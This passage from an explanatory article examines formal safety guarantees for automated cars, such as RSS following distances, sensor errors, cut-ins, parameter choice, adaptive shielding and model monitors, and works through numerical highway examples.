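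Brakes also take time to build up force. If the ego car's braking rises steadily from zero to 6 m/s² over half a second, the car needs another 8 metres, so the safe distance grows from 60 to 68 metres. A crude correction is to count the whole half second as response time, which gives 82 metres because it ignores the braking already under way and assumes the car keeps accelerating. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up to the original RSS paper, allows a more exact correction. It describes each car's stop by a braking profile, a curve that gives the car's speed at every moment until it stops, and calls a gap safe if both cars can follow their profiles without touching.

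A proof about a simple model can often be extended to the real car by bounding the model's error. If the real car never strays more than $e$ metres from its planned position, a plan that stays more than $e$ metres from every obstacle is safe for the real car too. A car 2 metres wide in the centre of a 3.66-metre lane has 0.83 metres on either side. If $e$ is 0.3, the planner can use 0.53 metres of that. The planner must also start each new plan from the car's measured position, because otherwise the errors of successive plans could add up.

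*Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* similarly replaces the ego car's real controller, which may be too complicated to analyse, with a simpler function that bounds it, and calculates the minimum following distance from that bound.

Someone still has to establish the bound on how far the car strays from its plan. Test drives on a dry track don't show how far it strays when it aquaplanes, and a bound large enough to cover aquaplaning might leave the car no room to drive.

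### Errors in measurement and limits of sight

The safety check uses measured values, and errors in speed do more harm than errors in distance. If the sensors overstate the gap by one metre, the car follows one metre too closely. If they measure both cars at 30 m/s when the ego car is travelling at 31 m/s and the leader at 29 m/s, the check requires a gap of 60 metres instead of the 70 metres needed.

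A sensor that derives speed from changes in distance is especially vulnerable to this. Two distance readings a tenth of a second apart, each wrong by up to 10 centimetres, can make the estimate of the leader's speed wrong by 2 m/s, which changes the calculated safe distance by about 7.5 metres. Averaging over more readings reduces the error, but the car then takes longer to detect that the leader is braking.

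If sensor errors have a known limit, the car can assume the worst values within it and the safety proof still holds. Many have no such limit. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the engineers allow for three standard deviations. At ten independent readings per second, a reading falls outside the allowance on the dangerous side about once every 74 seconds. One bad reading rarely causes a crash, but Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of them always has some probability. Taking enough repeated measurements to push that probability below one in a billion per hour could take longer than the control system allows. Errors are also often not independent. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade every reading for minutes.

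Missing an object is worse than misplacing it, because a planner can allow for errors in measured position but not for a stopped car that the software has not detected. *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2024) presents a planner that keeps only actions that pass an extended RSS check and ranks them with weights learned from human driving. According to the thesis, this requires sensors that cover all directions up to some range and detect every object in view. The car must also know its own position almost exactly and follow its planned trajectory with negligible error, and it needs a detailed map that contains every relevant traffic rule.

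Objects can also be out of sight behind a crest or a bend. If the ego car has a clear view of 80 metres and must be able to stop for a stationary car, then under the RSS assumptions it can drive at up to about 85 km/h with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², or about 71 km/h with 4 m/s². Highway drivers often go faster, trusting that nothing is standing in the lane.

### When other drivers break the rules

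Following too closely is among the most common mistakes other drivers make. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), counts 23,190 recorded driving errors on German motorways in 2022, of which 6,971 (30%) were failures to keep enough distance.

Breaking a condition affects the guarantees described so far in different ways. In the table, "fails" means that the proof no longer applies, though the car may still avoid a crash.

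| What goes wrong | Single-lane theorem: no collision with the leader | Fail-safe planning: a safe escape always exists | RSS: the ego car never causes a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego car brakes more weakly than assumed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Leader brakes harder than assumed | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Another car cuts in too closely | Fails | Holds if the reachable sets include the cut-in | Holds |
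| Sensors miss a stationary object | Fails | Fails | Fails |

RSS comes off best when others misbehave because its claim concerns only fault.

A leader can slow down faster than assumed for several reasons. Koopman and colleagues mention better brakes or tyres fitted after purchase, the strength of the driver's leg, and a boulder that falls onto the road in front of the leader. A car that hits a boulder stops far more abruptly than brakes could stop it, so for the ego car it is nearly a stationary obstacle.

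Small violations may be harmless because the worst-case conditions rarely all occur together. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the ego car needs 11 metres more than the 60 it has. But about 11 of those 60 metres allow for the ego car accelerating during its response time, so a car that holds its speed would stop just short of the leader. The proof doesn't guarantee this outcome, because it depends on the ego car happening not to accelerate.

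A close cut-in breaks the induction in a different way. The proof that the margin can't run out between two decisions assumes that the same car stays in front, but a cut-in replaces that car and the margin drops at once. Suppose a car pulls in 30 metres ahead, with both at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and then holds its speed. If the ego car takes a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it drives without a guarantee for 1.8 seconds and slows to 91 km/h before it restores a safe distance. If the other car had braked at 8 m/s² as it pulled in, the ego car would have hit it at 54 km/h.

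The reverse manoeuvre, which test engineers call a cut-out, can be just as dangerous. For example, the ego car may be following 60 metres behind a leader that swerves at the last moment around a broken-down car, which is then 90 metres ahead of the ego car. If the ego car holds its speed for a second and then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the broken-down car at 48 km/h, even though its distance to the leader was safe throughout. To rule out this crash, the ego car would have to see past the leader or follow at 116 metres.

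Construction zones can violate several of the conditions the guarantees depend on, even when everyone drives well. Cones close a lane that the map shows as open, temporary markings cross the old ones, and a worker may wave traffic over a solid line. A planner that takes its rules from a stored map, such as Wang's, enforces the wrong constraints there, and a proof that the car will stay in its lane has little value if the lane leads into a barrier. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car forced out of its intended operating conditions should switch to a defensive mode, which in most cases brings it to a stop. Since stopping on a highway is dangerous, it may be better to keep such a car off roads with construction zones until its software can handle them.

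### Testing the parameters on recorded drivers

Wang checked how many of 12,380 lane changes recorded on German highways in the highD dataset would count as safe under different assumptions about braking. Wang assumed response times of 0.5 seconds for the automated car and 0.7 seconds for other drivers. The table gives the share that pass.

| Follower's braking | Leader's braking 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 12 m/s² |
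|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 87.7% | 77.5% | 56.3% | 51.1% |
| 8 m/s² | – | 88.6% | 76.1% | 67.7% |
| 10 m/s² | – | – | 88.9% | 80.4% |
| 12 m/s² | – | – | – | 88.5% |

When the leader and follower can brake equally hard, the share stays between 87% and 89%, however strong their brakes are. It falls to about half when the leader can brake twice as hard as the follower. For 4,604 merges from entry ramps in a second German dataset, the shares range from 66% to 96% and follow the same pattern.

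These figures are probably too favourable to the drivers. In Wang's printed formula, the leader keeps its speed during the follower's response time and only then brakes. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the response time cancels out, and if they can also brake equally hard, the required gap is zero. RSS assumes that the leader brakes immediately. At 30 m/s with a response time of half a second, this adds 15 metres to the required gap, so fewer lane changes would pass.

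Neither dataset contains a crash, although as many as half of the lane changes fail the strictest test. Wang takes this as a sign that the formula doesn't match how people drive, and cites Naumann and colleagues, who studied the RSS parameters in 2021. They argue that most human violations come from additional assumptions drivers make. For example, a driver who can see an empty road beyond the car ahead doesn't expect that car to stop suddenly.

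Wang's planner allows a shorter distance to the leader when the ego car can see the vehicle in front of it. This produces more natural driving, but the guarantee then relies on an assumption about why the leader would brake rather than how hard it can brake. If the leader brakes hard for a deer that the ego car's sensors can't see, the shorter distance may not be enough.

Engineers can also take the parameters from recorded traffic, but this is risky because the recordings only show how hard drivers happened to brake, and their cars could brake much harder. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* reports a maximum deceleration in highD of 4.4 m/s² for cars and 3.2 m/s² for trucks, and uses these values in several safety metrics. With 4.4 m/s² as the leader's limit in the 60-metre example, a gap of 16 metres would seem to be enough. If the leader then braked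 at 8 m/s², the car behind would hit it after two seconds, with a speed difference of 43 km/h.

*SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts the motion of traffic, likewise infers the limits for braking and acceleration from the recent paths of nearby vehicles, partly to avoid excessive caution. This is reasonable for a forecast, which has to predict typical behaviour, but a safety filter needs limits that cover extreme behaviour.

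### What worst-case values cost

Assuming the worst about these uncertainties means keeping a long distance, which reduces the number of cars a road can carry. If every car in a lane is 5 metres long, travels at 30 m/s and keeps 60 metres behind the one ahead, about 1,660 cars pass each hour. At 103 metres the number falls to 1,000, and at 487 metres to 220. Other drivers would also cut into the long gaps, forcing the automated car to drop back each time.

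*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends milder assumptions on the grounds that human drivers don't expect the car ahead to brake as hard as a race car. A vehicle that did would be safe but of little use, and would slow traffic and annoy other drivers. *Vision Zero* goes further and presents its braking profiles as part of a method that should eliminate accidents without reducing traffic flow. But a profile only describes how a car stops, so it shortens the safe distance only if the ego car can stop better than the standard formula assumes, or if engineers assume that the car ahead will brake more gently.

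A quicker response is the more convincing way to recover the lost capacity, because it depends only on the ego car. With a response time of half a second, the distance in the example is 39 metres and the lane carries about 2,450 cars an hour. But the gain is smaller than the loss from bad brakes. A car with this response time and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² still needs 79 metres.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is built to drive in, into many small regions called micro-ODDs. Each region has its own limits on friction, slope and braking, and its own safe distance, which engineers can prove and test separately. The car then keeps long distances only where it needs them. At 25 m/s, the paper's formula requires 40.5 metres if the ego car can count on braking at 0.6 g (about 6 m/s²) and the leader can't brake harder than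 1 g. It requires 100 metres if the ego car might manage only 0.3 g behind the same leader, and 695 metres on ice.

This keeps probability out of the proofs, but the car can still choose the wrong region. Koopman and colleagues accept this and want the choice to depend on prior expectations as well as measurements. For example, when the temperature is near freezing, a car should assume there is ice on a bridge before it has detected any.

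The car also has to make the change early enough. Suppose the ego car follows at 60 metres and learns that guaranteed braking on the next stretch will be 4 m/s² instead of 6. If it slows to 28 m/s while the leader stays at 30, the required distance becomes 85 metres, and the car needs about 13 seconds and 350 metres to open that gap. No choice of region helps if the car detects ice only after driving onto it.

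### Proofs with parameters that the car estimates

Because the single-lane theorem leaves the guaranteed braking $b_{\min}$ as a symbol, a car could in principle update its value as it collects more data about the road. It is difficult to do this without invalidating the proof, and Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed a programming language for it in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. They prove safety in dL once, in advance, using symbols for the upper and lower bounds on unknown quantities. While the system runs, statistical estimates tighten these bounds, so the shield permits more actions.

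Their examples in the opening part of the work are trains, but the reasoning transfers easily to a car in its lane. The controller commands an acceleration $u$, and the vehicle actually accelerates at $\theta u+\varphi$. The factor $\theta$ describes how well the brakes obey, and $\varphi$ is a constant push, for instance from a slope. Neither is known exactly. If $B$ is the hardest braking that the controller can command, the vehicle can count on a deceleration of

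$$\underline{\theta}B-\overline{\varphi},$$

where $\underline{\theta}$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\overline{\varphi}$ an upper bound on $\varphi$. With $B=6$, a car that knows only that $\theta\ge 0.8$ and $\varphi\le 0.3$ has guaranteed braking of 4.5 m/s² and needs 89 metres in the running example. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.1, guaranteed braking rises to 5.6 m/s² and the distance falls to 66 metres.

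The estimates come from ordinary driving. When the command changes from −1 to −3 m/s² and the measured acceleration changes from −0.8 to −2.7, the ratio of the two changes gives an estimate of 0.95 for $\theta$. Each measurement contains random noise of a known size, so the software combines many measurements to compute a bound that has only a small, stated probability of being wrong. The designers must also prove that tightening the bound never reclassifies a safe state as unsafe, because otherwise the vehicle could lose its guarantee as its estimates improve.

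A second version handles a slope that changes along the track by assuming a limit on how quickly the slope's effect can change. If the downhill push here is at most 0.2 m/s² and changes by no more than 0.001 m/s² per metre, then 100 metres further on it is at most 0.3 m/s². Each measurement therefore becomes gradually less useful as the car moves on.

The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, since each estimate may be wrong. Feng and colleagues limit the total chance of error and show that a learning system can decide when to use up that allowance. The guarantee is formally weaker than the original theorem but may be stronger in practice, because an engineer who picks a fixed value for $b_{\min}$ may also be wrong and usually doesn't know how likely that is.

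On a highway, the most doubtful assumption is that real braking is proportional to commanded braking. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², a car can still brake at 1 or 2 m/s² as commanded. The estimate of $\theta$ would then be close to 1, and the formula would predict almost 6 m/s² of braking, which the tyres can't deliver. The car can measure the limit only by braking hard enough to reach it. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars might occasionally test their brakes, but say this needs much more work.

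### Several models at once, and noticing when all are wrong

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set of complete models instead of one model with adjustable bounds. Each model has its own differential equations, controller and dL proof. The system may take an action only if every remaining model permits it. After each step, the system removes any models that contradict what it observed.

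Full braking might slow the car at 6 m/s² in one model and at 4 m/s² in another. Until the second model is ruled out, the car has to keep the 103 metres that model requires. If a short burst of full braking slows the car at 6 m/s², the second model is ruled out and 60 metres are enough. One version of the algorithm looks for actions that rule models out. This is a sensible way to become less cautious on an empty road, but in traffic a test at full braking would endanger the driver behind.

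The method works only if the initial set of models includes an accurate one. Every state must also have at least one action that is allowed under all the remaining models. This condition can fail on a highway when cars are close in front and behind. The ego car may have to brake under a model in which the leader brakes hard, but accelerate under a model in which the follower never brakes.

The elimination step also suits unknowns that stay fixed, such as a car's load during a trip, but friction can change within a few metres. If the car rules out an icy-road model in a dry valley, that model may still be the right one at the top of the pass, so the car would have to restore its full set of models whenever conditions might have changed.

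Besides monitors for the controller's actions, Fulton and Platzer use model monitors, which check whether the observed change of state was possible under the model. Model monitors detect the kind of mismatch found between highway-env and its specification.

A warning helps more when the trouble develops slowly. If the brakes fade on a long descent, the monitor may detect the weaker braking several bends before an emergency, which gives the car time to widen its gap. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the monitor can't detect the error until the emergency has begun. The ego car would already be trying to brake as hard as it could, so the warning wouldn't help.

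Once no model fits the observations, the theorem no longer applies. The car still has to respond, and braking is usually the best guess. Fulton and Platzer note that earlier formal methods suggested ways to use safety constraints after an assumption fails, but without a guarantee.

### Who chooses the numbers

At present, mostly the people who write the software choose the values of the RSS parameters. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, in the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, describes its values as suggestions that are open for discussion and can change at any time. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which searches highD for dangerous situations, uses guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², mainly because this value, with a response time of 0.6 seconds, makes the RSS distance roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should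 be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the formula gives 48 metres and the rule of thumb gives 50.

Matching a familiar rule has some merit, because a car that keeps the customary distance fits into traffic. But the formula is supposed to use the car's braking ability to test whether a distance is safe, and here the distance determines the braking ability the car must have. If a loaded car can't brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road, matching the rule doesn't make its following distance safe.

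The IEEE 2846 standard, published in 2022, specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model should take into account, such as how hard they may brake and how long they may take to respond, but it doesn't prescribe values for them.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, assesses an automated system by comparing it with mathematical models of a competent and careful human driver in simulated traffic. The scenarios include a close cut-in, a cut-out that reveals a slower vehicle, and a lead vehicle that brakes unexpectedly. The single-lane theorem doesn't cover the first two. The model driver also needs a response time and a braking limit, so those numbers must still be chosen.
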